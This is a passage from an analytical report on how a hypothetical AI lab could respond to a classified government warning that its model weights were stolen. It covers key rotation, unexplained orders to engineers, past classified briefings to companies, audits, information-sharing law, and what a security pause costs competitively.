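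In the final week, the hunters compare the amount of traffic that left each weight server with the amount expected from normal work. An unexplained 500 gigabytes might be a compressed copy of a 2-terabyte model. The chief can also bring the agency a printed list of fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) for the lab's weight files. If the agency has the fingerprint of a stolen file, officials can identify the exact version without revealing how they got the fingerprint, although a compressed copy would have a different one. If the hunters see signs that the intruder has returned, CISA advises containing the activity and going back to the investigation. Recovery from a modern incident often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, so the lab would probably still be recovering after Day 30.

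If the hunters have found nothing by Day 14, the outside firm reports no evidence of an intruder, and the chief executive asks why the lab should keep paying for the search. The lab can still replace the keys as a drill and rebuild the build system over the following month as an upgrade. Pausing the training run or buying new hardware would be much harder to justify.

At this point the chief should go back to the agency with a narrower request. On Day 1 the chief could say only that the engineers needed to know more, but by Day 15 the chief can show which systems the hunters searched and what they would do with one more fact, such as the week of the theft. The agency could release that fact in a tear line or grant the head of the build team a one-time read-in. If it refuses both, the lab will reach Day 30 with its next model less than two weeks from completion and an intruder possibly still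 in its build system.

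## Whether engineers carry out orders that are not explained

The 30-day plan depends on careful work by engineers, most of whom have heard only a general reason for it, or none. The security chief rarely lacks the authority to give the orders, since an employer can normally tell its staff to replace a password without explaining why. But the chief can't check most of the work, and an engineer who thinks an order is pointless can carry it out exactly as written and still leave the intruder a way in.

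Suppose the build system uses 400 keys and the intruder has copied five of them. If the engineers replace 95% of the keys and miss the rest at random, the chance that the intruder still has a working key is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they replace 99%, it falls to about 5%. The real risk is probably higher, because people tend to skip old keys on machines that nobody fully understands, and an intruder has good reason to prefer those keys.

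### What a reason adds

The reason for an order can persuade an engineer that the task is worth doing. It also shows how urgent the task is compared with their other work, and helps them adapt an order that doesn't fit the system.

Engineers need to know the reason for an order to adapt it well. When they replace a key, they often let the old one keep working for a week or two so that no forgotten program breaks. This is sensible in a routine replacement, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has the old key. An engineer who knew about the theft would shut off the old keys at once and accept some broken programs. If the chief can't give the reason, the order has to specify that old keys stop working at midnight on Sunday, even if something breaks. The chief has to anticipate every such choice in a system that the engineers know far better.

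### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The decision depended heavily on what each employee expected to gain or lose personally. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a point, after which compliance drops, and that managers should save this limited willingness to comply for the rules that matter most.

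Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, criticized companies that still rely on rules and punishments. They analyzed interviews with 126 employees and found that people broke rules mainly because they thought security got in the way of productive work.

Interviews show how people explain their own behavior, but may not show what would change it. These employees were also talking about permanent rules, whereas the chief wants specialists to carry out one urgent order. But the idea of a budget does apply to the surprise drills that would help hide a real response. The same engineers do every drill, so the lab should give them the next day off and move their deadlines, which eases the burden on them without revealing anything.

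A badly run drill could also weaken the response to a real order. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organizations do or don't install software fixes, similarly says that fixes damage the reputation of patching when they are slow, difficult or cause unexpected problems.

### Trials that varied the explanation

Several research teams have tested explanations directly. They find insecure websites, randomly send the owners different versions of a notice, and count the repairs.

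Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, studied 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed private files or technical details. Every notice sent to them identified the problem, and about half also described how an attacker could exploit it. The table shows how many recipients had fixed everything after a month.

| Notice | Without the attack description | With it |
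|---|---|---|
| Letter | 64.3% | 51.9% |
| Email | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Both | 52.0% | 45.3% |

Only 4.3% of the operators who received no notice had fixed their sites, so notices helped a great deal. Describing the danger did not help further and may have led fewer operators to fix their sites. That drop came mostly from letters about one fairly mild problem, a page that displays a server's settings. Maass and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation may have made the risk look smaller or the letter look like a scam, but neither explains why emails with the same wording did no worse. Among the 305 recipients who had clearly read the notice, the two versions worked about equally well.

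Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, notified 581 owners of hacked websites. Some notices were neutral, some warned that the hosting company might block the site, and some warned of damage to the site's reputation. Neither the type of notice nor its sender made a significant difference. After eight weeks and two notices, 58% of the sites were still compromised. The researchers interviewed 42 owners who had done nothing, many of whom had overlooked the notice or taken it for spam. Nine didn't think the hack was important enough to deal with right away.

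Practical details seem to help more than warnings do. In a 2016 trial, Li and colleagues got the best results by putting detailed information in the message itself, although most recipients still did nothing. Mirian (2023), in *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation*, reported that repairs rose from 3% to 78% after notices to system administrators were redesigned to require less work. The chief can therefore give the engineers exact commands, a list of machines, and a test that confirms the old keys no longer work, without mentioning the warning.

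The low repair rates in these trials are weak evidence of how engineers at an AI lab would respond. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues found in 2016 that only 5.8% of their 35,832 reports reached anyone, but that owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. Engineers at the lab will read a message from their security chief. But all the notices told people what was wrong with their own websites. The chief may have to give an order without naming any problem, and none of these trials tested whether people would follow such an order.

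### A government list that gives few reasons

The closest large-scale counterpart to an unexplained order is CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive issued in 2021, required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. An entry names the product and the flaw, but usually not who is exploiting it or how CISA knows.

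Tod Beardsley, who ran the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that most of the evidence for its listings comes from security companies and other outside organizations, but that confidential government reporting contributes in rare cases. Some federal engineers have therefore probably made repairs because of confidential reporting they never saw.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans covering more than a million organizations. Half of the flaws listed in the catalog were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listing may not have caused all of that difference, because the flaws attackers favor attract attention anyway. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that the advantage almost disappeared for flaws of medium severity. Organizations met CISA's deadlines only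 40% of the time.

Formal authority seemed to help. Edwards found that agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than other organizations to meet the deadlines. CISA reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at those agencies. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were free to ignore the deadlines. Both groups could read the same sparse entries, so the gap can't be due to the agencies getting a better explanation. Much of it is probably due to deadlines and supervision.

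Organizations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times faster if criminals had used them in ransomware attacks, according to SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws*, but this may not show that giving a reason speeds up repairs. Edwards notes that CISA made its ransomware label public only in October 2023, so organizations probably made many of these repairs before they could see it. CISA also tended to give such flaws shorter deadlines.

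More recent data point to a shortage of time. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyzed more than a billion repair records held by Qualys, a security company. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The typical time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. Qualys sells software that automates repairs, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual work can't keep up, but growth on that scale is still a plausible explanation for the larger share of open cases.

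Overloaded engineers need to know what to do first, and they can't learn that from the list alone. Beardsley calculated that only 483 of the 1,488 flaws listed in January 2026 would let an attacker break in directly over the network, without a login or a mistake by a user. In June, CISA (2026) replaced the directive, telling agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and defer the others. About 1% of agencies' flaws are in the group to be fixed fastest, according to AFCEA, a defense and technology association. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defends the deferrals, arguing that agencies would ignore an order to fix everything promptly.

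The chief has far more control over one lab than CISA does over a hundred agencies, and AI agents can do much of the routine work. But the chief's orders, like CISA's, still compete with other work, so an order marked urgent should list what engineers may put off. Engineers will also take it more seriously if the chief rarely marks anything urgent.

### No reason, a partial reason or a false one

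The chief can keep the secret by giving no reason: "Replace these keys by Sunday. I can't discuss why." This is honest, but it encourages engineers to guess the reason.

The chief can also give a reason that is true but incomplete, such as the public warnings that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI labs. This is misleading if the chief would not have given the same order for that reason alone. A careful chief might well replace old keys because of public warnings, but almost nobody would pause a training run because of them, so an engineer who heard only that explanation for a pause would come away with a false belief. The chief could say, "That's one reason, and I don't always give all of them," but would have to say the same about ordinary security work to avoid singling out the order prompted by the classified warning.

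A false reason might be that an auditor found weak keys, when there was no audit. The argument for giving one is that a dull explanation would stop the guessing that could expose the source. By comparison, the harm to sixteen engineers who believe in an imaginary audit for a month seems small. The British used the wartime flights over convoys to deceive the enemy, not their own aircrews, so the flights are not a precedent for deceiving staff.

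The argument succeeds only if the engineers believe the story. They run the systems and can ask to see the auditor's report, and an AI agent can search the lab's tickets for it in a minute. The main benefit of a false reason would be to conceal the real one. It can't be expected to produce better work, since the more alarming notices achieved little in the German trials.

The cover story must also lead engineers to the right repair. If they hear that an auditor found weak keys, they will replace the weak ones and leave the strong ones alone, including any the intruder has copied. If the chief instead claims that a laptop holding every build key was stolen, they will replace all the keys immediately, but they will look for misuse of the laptop and not for a program hidden on a build server. A story has to resemble the truth to guide the repair well, so it also reveals more of the secret.

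A false reason is worth giving only if it is likely to do less harm than giving no reason. Suppose an order without a reason carries a 4% chance of exposing the source, a false reason cuts this to 2%, and the engineers have a 30% chance of discovering the lie within a year. The lie is then worth telling only if exposing the source would do more than 15 times as much harm as losing the engineers' trust. Some officials would accept that trade, but an engineer who learns that there was no audit will wonder what the chief was hiding. If one discovery in 15 exposed the source, the lie would not reduce the overall risk of exposure.

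Some staff might agree in advance to be given false explanations in rare emergencies, and defenders of the practice might cite that consent. But engineers who have agreed that the chief may lie to them have good reason to doubt later explanations, including true ones. The false story would also enter the lab's records, where it could mislead insurers or investors who never agreed to the practice.

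Giving engineers a false reason for an order may be justified in exceptional cases, such as when an agency needs a suspected spy on the build team to keep working undisturbed for a few days. For ordinary repairs, a false reason adds too little secrecy to be worth the risk of a bad repair and a loss of trust.

### A rule agreed in advance

A lab could instead tell everyone in advance that some security orders will come without reasons. Engineers can agree to this without defeating its purpose, because they can still believe any explanations they do receive. In the federal directive, CISA similarly gave agencies 60 days to assign responsibilities and set up a process for fixing flaws that it would list later.

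The lab's rule might include these terms:

- The chief may order staff to replace keys, rebuild machines, cut access or slow outgoing traffic without giving a reason.
- The order must state the required result, the deadline and the work that can wait.
- Engineers may ask what result the chief wants and may object that the order will break something. The chief must answer both.
- Nobody may give a false reason.
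- The same terms apply to drills.

The right to object restores some of what engineers lose when they don't hear the reason for an order. If an engineer replies that shutting off a key at midnight will stop the lab's service for hospitals, the chief can, without mentioning the theft, exempt that one key for a day and have somebody watch every use of it.

### When the order is wrong

An order that nobody may question can be mistaken. The agency's tentative assessment may be wrong, or the chief, who had to leave all notes in the secure room, may have misremembered which system the officials named. A chief could also use a supposed secret to win a larger budget or take access away from a rival's team. An outsider might imitate the chief's voice by phone and order an engineer to install a program falsely described as clean. Training staff to obey unexplained orders makes this impersonation easier.

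The simplest protection is to limit what such an order can do. It may remove access, but it may not give access to anyone new, delete logs or put a particular employee under surveillance. Engineers should also confirm every order in person or by calling a number they already have. People do this readily when they are suspicious. In the trial by Maass and colleagues, nine recipients telephoned the researchers, often to check that the notice was real, even though the notice gave no phone number. One went through the university's main switchboard.

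CISA's catalog shows how outsiders can partly check a decision that rests on secret evidence. Beardsley explains that, to be listed, a flaw must have a public identification number, a reasonable fix, evidence that someone has exploited it, and some relevance to the federal government. Anyone can look up the number and the fix, even if the evidence of exploitation is confidential. CISA has reason to be strict because each entry creates work for more than 100 agencies, so a mistaken one would be expensive. When Beardsley wrote, CISA had still not listed BlackLotus, a known Windows flaw, because it had no straightforward fix.

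A second executive at the lab could check that the order matches the warning, but only if the agency has briefed that person too. If it has briefed only the security chief, an uncleared executive can still judge how disruptive the order would be, whether the lab can reverse it, and who would lose access. The agency might also be willing to confirm to the chief executive that it met with the security chief. That would rule out an invented meeting, but the security chief could still have exaggerated what the agency said.

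A time limit helps with measures that continue, such as a traffic cap or a pause in training. The order could lapse after 14 days unless the second executive renews it, which would also give the chief a reason to ask the agency whether the danger has passed. A time limit doesn't help with a key replacement, because nothing is left to lapse once the engineers have finished. For those orders, the lab needs a later review by someone the agency is willing to brief, perhaps a cleared board member. The reviewer should report on drills and real orders together, because a separate count of real orders could reveal how many warnings the lab had received. The report could say, for instance, that all six orders that year followed the rule.

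## What earlier classified warnings to companies changed

American agencies have given companies classified warnings for well over a decade, and four of these efforts left enough of a public record to compare. Officials briefed computer makers in 2010, banks in 2013, companies that used or might buy a Russian antivirus product in 2016 and 2017, and satellite operators in 2022. The evidence is mostly news reports, and much of it comes from people who organized or attended the briefings.

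### What counts as a change

A change of practice is a specific measure that a company took because of the warning and still had in place, say, a year later. Executives who hear a secret briefing may become alarmed, call a meeting or ask for more money, but these reactions alone don't make their systems harder to break into.

Suppose the lab in the worked case announces another $20 million for security a week after the briefing. If the board had already approved the money in the spring, the warning didn't cause the spending. Replacing every key once is a useful repair, but it changes the lab's practice only if the lab keeps replacing them on a schedule. If the lab starts building its software on two separate sets of machines and still does so a year later, that is a specific and lasting change. Showing that the warning caused it is harder, since the lab might have done the same after reading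 about SolarWinds. Good evidence would be a dated order from someone who heard the warning, or a comparison with a similar lab that didn't hear it.

For each case, it helps to know who heard the warning and at what level, what they could pass on, what changed afterward, and how outsiders found out.

### Computer makers, 2010

The Enduring Security Framework, a partnership between government and industry, began at the end of 2008. In its early years, it brought chief executives of technology and defense companies to Washington two or three times a year for classified briefings, giving them top-secret clearances that lasted one day. At a session in spring 2010, officials told executives from companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard, "We can turn your computer into a brick," according to a participant quoted in Michigan Public's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs*, a 2012 NPR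 story.

An attacker could make a computer useless by installing a malicious update to its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The manufacturers already knew about the underlying design problem, but they hadn't realized that an intruder could use it to destroy a computer. After the briefing, they ordered a reconfiguration to fix the flaw.

The executives could not lawfully repeat the classified part of the briefing to their engineers, but they may not have needed to, because an engineer who already knows about a design problem can fix it once the chief executive makes it a priority.

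This is the best evidence in the four cases that a classified warning changed something, although it has gaps. The story doesn't name any manufacturer that made the fix or give a date for it. In April 2011, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines telling manufacturers to make computers accept only firmware updates with a valid digital signature. The manufacturers therefore had a public reason to do much the same thing within about a year of the briefing. Signed updates have since become common, so the protection probably lasted, but the briefing may only have made manufacturers adopt it sooner.

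Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of the security company Mandiant, knew of a chief executive for whom a briefing under the program by General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, was "a life-changing experience". Bejtlich said the briefing had colored everything about how the executive thought about the problem, but he did not mention any measure that the executive's company took, so his account does not show that the program changed what the company did.

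### Banks, 2013

For most of a year, attackers repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference. FBI official Richard McFeely said the subject was "who was behind the keyboards", according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2013). (American Banker's headline, *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings*, gives a much lower number of people, perhaps because the writer confused the bankers with the offices.) US intelligence officials attributed the attacks to Iran, but McFeely would not say what the banks had heard.

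Even without a secret briefing, the banks knew they were under attack, and they had already spent millions of dollars on getting back online and staying there. Knowing who the attacker was could help a bank judge how long the attacks might last. It helps much less with blocking them, because filtering a flood of traffic works in much the same way whoever sends it. Neither report identifies a measure that a bank took because of the conference.

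Information that could be shared more widely had a clearer effect. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security notified 129 other countries of 130,000 internet addresses used in the attacks. Many belonged to virus-infected computers that the attackers had directed at the banks, and FBI officials said the notices had helped other countries clean some of them. These repairs were made abroad and weren't changes in the banks' own practices, but they show that technicians can use an address to find and fix infected computers when it isn't restricted to a secure room.

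McFeely also said the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping targeted companies informed and had since turned around completely. He was the official responsible for that work, so he was assessing his own agency's performance.

### Kaspersky software, 2016–17

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based company best known for its antivirus software. Antivirus software has to read almost every file on a computer and can send suspicious ones back to its maker, so a hostile maker could use it to spy. US officials believed that Russian intelligence was using the company this way, which Kaspersky has always denied.

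The FBI was urging American companies to drop Kaspersky by 2016, according to CyberScoop's 2017 article *FBI pushes private sector to cut ties with Kaspersky*. The bureau reportedly gave priority to energy companies and others that run industrial control systems, and also briefed large technology companies that had business arrangements with Kaspersky. Officials gave a high-level overview of the intelligence agencies' assessment. CyberScoop does not specify whether the information was classified, so some of it may have been unclassified.

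Several companies that used industrial control systems followed the advice, for example by signing deals with Kaspersky's competitors. At least one major energy company decided against a contract with Kaspersky. The big technology companies were less receptive.

A government official attributed the first group's cooperation to an exceptional sense of urgency, and the briefings did follow attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Ease of switching may also have mattered. An energy company can choose another antivirus supplier when its contract runs out, and the executive who orders the change doesn't have to tell the purchasing department why. A technology company that had built Kaspersky's software into its own products would have to redesign them and explain the change to customers.

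These decisions were specific, and CyberScoop links them to the briefings. It is harder to tell how long the warnings mattered, because the government soon acted publicly against Kaspersky. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products, and in 2024 the Commerce Department banned their sale in the United States. A company without Kaspersky software in 2025 might have lacked it because it could no longer buy it.

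The public learned of a possible reason for the warnings only in October 2017, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian state hackers had used Kaspersky software to help steal NSA tools, apparently in 2015. It is unclear whether the companies that switched suppliers had heard about this theft or acted on a general assessment.

A change of practice shows that a warning had an effect, but the warning may still have been wrong. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called the government's campaign against Kaspersky "purely political", and a company that received only an overview could do little to check the claims. A mistaken classified report that led a lab to rebuild its systems would also count as having had an effect.

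### Satellite operators, 2022

At the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian military hackers knocked much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network offline. US intelligence officials worried about other satellite operators and arranged a classified briefing for their executives. Executives without clearances received one-time read-ins, according to Via Satellite. Erin Miller, who directed the industry's information-sharing center, said the government had issued a "significant number" of them.

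Kevin Coggins, a board member of the center, called this unprecedented, although computer makers and bankers had been treated similarly years before. Miller declined to describe the attacks that prompted the briefing. Neither she nor Coggins named any measure that an operator took afterward.

Coggins described how the government can help people it isn't allowed to brief. He compared it to a neighborhood watch in which he could tell the neighbors "they ought to put a deadlock on their front door" but not why. The security chief in the worked case is in a similar position. But Coggins gave no example of an operator that had acted on this kind of advice.

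At the conference where Coggins and Miller spoke, Niv David, cybersecurity director at the telecoms company Ericsson, objected from the audience: "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry." Researchers at Sentinel Labs had analyzed the program used against Viasat's terminals and found it generic and reusable, so it could threaten many more companies than those at the briefing. They published their analysis, which any engineer could use to look for the program.

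In March 2022 CISA and the FBI also published an advisory with protective measures for satellite operators and their customers. If an operator tightened its remote access that spring, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the reason was the secret briefing, the public advisory or the news about Viasat.

### Comparing the cases

| Warning | Specific measure | Because of the warning? | Still in place later? |
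|---|---|---|---|
| Computer makers, 2010 | Fixed a firmware flaw | Probably, at least in part | Probably, with help from a public standard |
| Banks, 2013 | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Kaspersky, 2016–17 | Some companies chose competitors | Yes, according to CyberScoop | Unclear, because public bans followed |
| Satellite operators, 2022 | None reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |

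Briefing senior executives may be necessary for a warning to bring about change, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The warnings to computer makers may have worked because they reached a handful of chief executives who could change the design of millions of machines on their own. The bank and satellite briefings also reached executives, but no comparable change is on record.

The Kaspersky case suggests that companies change more easily when they can swap one product for another. That can't be the whole explanation, because the computer makers had to redesign something.

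A better explanation is that both of these warnings identified something an executive could order people to fix or stop using. The bank briefing was about who the attackers were. Coggins said the satellite briefing covered "threats and behaviors", which may have included useful details, but he mentioned no specific repair. This explanation rests on four cases, and reporters may find it easier to learn about a new supplier than about a change to a bank's filters.

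Public advice or action accompanied or followed all four warnings, so it can't explain why only two produced a reported change. It could still help a change last, because a public standard gives an engineer a reason to keep a protection after everyone who attended the secret briefing has left the company. The Enduring Security Framework now publishes unclassified guides, including one from 2022 on the security of build systems. The security chief in the worked case could cite that guide when ordering many of the same protections.

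None of the four cases closely matches the worked case. The computer makers heard about a weakness in their products, the Kaspersky briefings concerned a supplier, and the banks could see the attacks for themselves. The satellite briefing dealt with threats to a whole industry. No agency in these cases publicly acknowledged telling a company that a hidden intruder had copied its most valuable files.

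Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into telecoms companies, would be a closer match, because the intruders were inside the companies' own networks. But the public record doesn't show what was in a classified warning to any particular carrier or what the carrier did in response. Carriers also had public advice to act on, because American and allied agencies published a guide to securing telecoms networks in December 2024.

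### The cases nobody hears about

The publicly known warnings may be unrepresentative. Suppose agencies gave 100 classified warnings and 60 led to a lasting change. If the public heard about one in 30 successes and one in 10 failures, it would know of two successes and four failures and might conclude that most warnings don't work. If it heard about one in 10 successes and one in 40 failures, it would know of six successes and one failure. Two reported changes in four known cases are therefore very weak evidence of the true rate.

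Agencies and companies both have good reasons to keep successes secret. An agency that describes a successful repair may expose its source, and the company may not want customers to know that it needed the repair. Jami Wise's account of NSA working with four partners to protect a company's technology describes a success that an official chose to disclose, but even that account doesn't name the companies or the technology.

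A company that ignores a classified warning faces little public criticism, because hardly anyone knows about the warning. Some of these failures become public when officials complain to auditors or a frustrated participant talks to a reporter.

Most of the people who described these four cases had an interest in promoting information sharing. The story about the computer makers appeared while Congress was considering legislation on the subject. McFeely was presenting the FBI's new approach to victims, and Miller's organization had helped arrange the satellite briefing. The officials who described the Kaspersky briefings wanted companies to drop the product, and the publicity may have helped. People promoting these briefings would probably have mentioned a good repair if they could. Their silence about repairs at the banks and satellite operators is only weak evidence that there were no good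 ones, because secrecy may have prevented them from mentioning any.

### What auditors found

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by questioning agencies systematically instead of waiting for a leak. In 2023, GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organizations what made it hard to share information about cyber threats. Thirteen of the 21 mentioned limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. Only a shortage of money and staff came up as often. Because the questions were open-ended, these figures count the organizations that raised the problem and don't measure the damage it did.

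Intelligence reports often hide the names of American companies, and other agencies must follow special procedures to see them. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said they had difficulty getting the names of transport companies that classified reports described as targets. Without the names, TSA could not warn those companies. In the worked case, an agency could similarly read that a foreign service had stolen from an American AI lab without learning which lab.

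Other organizations told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could attend some classified briefings on transport, and that companies with operations abroad couldn't always see restricted information, even when it was unclassified. An industry council said that the information that agencies did share could be too vague to use. GAO also reported that Enhanced Cybersecurity Services had only about 15 participants in October 2022 and that CISA planned to retire it in fiscal year 2024.

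Federal departments face some of the same obstacles on their own networks. The *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, combined reviews of seven departments and offices for 2021 and 2022. The Commerce, Justice and Defense departments reported that agencies couldn't use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer the indicators. The security chief faces the same obstacle with the lab's logs, but has far less help.

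Officials at the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also complained that agencies classified threat information too highly, but the inspectors found that the samples they tested from both were properly classified. Both can be true, because the inspectors checked whether the markings were consistent with the sources used, and a marking can be correct under rules that are too strict.

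The inspectors counted the clearances that agencies had granted to share threat information with companies. The Department of Homeland Security authorized 236 in 2021 and 506 in 2022, and the FBI authorized 39 and 31 in the same years. Spread evenly, the total of 812 would be about 50 for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI can also give company staff short-term access after an abbreviated background investigation, which would suit an urgent warning better, but the inspectors did not report how many people received it.

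The inspectors concluded that sharing had improved, even though the number of indicators Homeland Security received through its automated system fell from about 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022. A smaller number of good indicators may well be more useful than millions of poor ones. But none of this shows whether companies changed anything. To find out, someone would have to track what recipients did with the indicators.

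GAO recommended in 2023 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, adopt outcome-based measures for its information-sharing plans. The office disagreed. Agencies may have private records of repairs that followed their warnings, but the published audits mostly cover procedures, clearances and the flow of information.

The inspectors' next review, the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2025), covered 2023 and 2024 and again found that sharing had improved but barriers remained. Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general recommended that CISA decide whether to keep the automated system.

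### The 2015 law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and some public disclosure requirements when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. GAO concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the policies and actions adopted under the law had helped sharing, partly through the development of automated tools.

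The law does not loosen the rules on classified information, so it would not help the security chief on the day of the briefing. But if the lab's engineers then hunted for the intruder and found their build server sending data to an unfamiliar address, the lab could share that address with CISA or rival labs with less fear of being sued. A rival might then find the same intruder without any agency revealing classified information.

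Congress has passed only temporary extensions of the law since its original ten-year term ended. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026.

Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups wanted the annual defense bill to renew the law for ten years. Only the House version of the bill included such a renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

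The lapses offer a rough test of how much the law matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Established members already have agreements and habits, while an AI lab new to sharing would have to decide whether to begin under a law that might soon expire.

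The law also predates today's AI companies. Daniel argued that its definitions could already cover much of what these companies need to share, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation. In a November 2026 report described by Bureaucracy Times, GAO relayed experts' concern that companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools because they are unsure about liability.

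### Opening the Pentagon's program to uncleared companies

To reach more companies, the Pentagon stopped requiring a facility clearance to join its main information-sharing program for defense contractors. Under a rule that took effect in April 2024, the program is open to contractors that keep certain sensitive but unclassified defense information on their own systems. More than 1,000 companies were already sharing information through the program's exchange in 2023, according to GAO.

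The clearance requirement had kept uncleared companies out of a program that already relied heavily on unclassified material. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center shares unclassified indicators with members through an online portal. The inspectors general, in their review of 2021 and 2022, mentioned only five classified threat products the center had produced and shared with contractors. An uncleared company that joined after the change could receive much of what the program offered, though the few classified products may have included the most important warnings.

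The Pentagon does not appear to have published an evaluation of the change. Even a large increase in membership would show only that more companies were receiving alerts. An evaluation would have to test whether the new members fixed problems sooner than they otherwise would have.

An AI lab with a Pentagon contract might qualify for the program if it holds the right kind of defense information. It could then show the program's unclassified alerts to its engineers, who could search the lab's logs for the listed addresses. But membership would not change who at the lab may hear a classified warning like the one in the worked case.

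## Whether a warning would change security in a fast-moving AI lab

The four earlier warnings are too few, and too unlike the worked case, to predict what an AI lab would do with one. Anyone who expects a warning to improve a lab's security has to argue for it step by step, and the argument needs six premises:

1. The warning reaches someone with the authority to act.
2. It is specific enough for that person to choose a repair.
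3. They can order the repair without disclosing anything classified.
4. The engineers carry it out properly.
5. The lab's leaders accept the delay.
6. The change lasts.

If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Even someone who thinks each premise is likely should therefore expect the warning to fail to change security about three times in four.

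The six steps probably aren't independent. Briefing the chief executive makes both the first and the fifth more likely to succeed. The second and third can conflict, because a precise warning makes it easier to choose a repair, but a precise repair can expose the source. If each step works 80% of the time, the overall chance could be anywhere from zero, if every warning fails at some step, to 80%, if the steps always succeed or fail together. One way to account for this is to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. If all six estimates are still 80%, the overall chance is 26%, whether or not the steps are independent.

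That figure is the chance of a lasting change, and even a temporary repair has some value.

In the worked case, the first four premises depend mostly on the agency, the security chief and the engineers, and the last two mostly on the lab's leaders.

### What a delay costs

AI executives tend to judge a delay by how much ground they would lose to competitors. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones.

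Suppose the invented lab has a 90-day lead over developers in the thief's country, which the theft of its next model would erase. The security chief puts the chance that the intruder is still inside at 70%, and the chance that such an intruder would get the model at 60%. If a full repair would prevent the theft, as the security chief believes, it saves an expected 0.7 × 0.6 × 90 days of lead, or about 38 days. The chief executive, who has heard only that the security chief had a meeting, might put the chance of an intruder at 5%, which lowers the expected saving to less than three days. Both would approve pausing training for a weekend to make the repair, but only the security chief would approve pausing it for a month.

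This calculation leaves out the lab's American rivals. If the lab stops training for a month, it falls a month behind them whether or not there was an intruder. Preventing the theft protects the whole American industry's lead, but only the lab that pauses loses time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

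DePue's post appears in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

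OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights. The critics are anonymous and may have left on bad terms, but OpenAI's reply is mostly about what was in the repository and doesn't dispute that so many people could read it.

AsiaOne also reports a large change in the other direction. In August 2026, according to one person, an executive named Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Few companies would take that many engineers off other work without a strong reason. The reason can't have been the discovery of a hidden recording device in an executive conference room, because the device was planted in October. A lab might make a change like this after receiving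 a classified warning, but it might also do so to prepare for selling shares to the public.

### Promises, walls and exceptions

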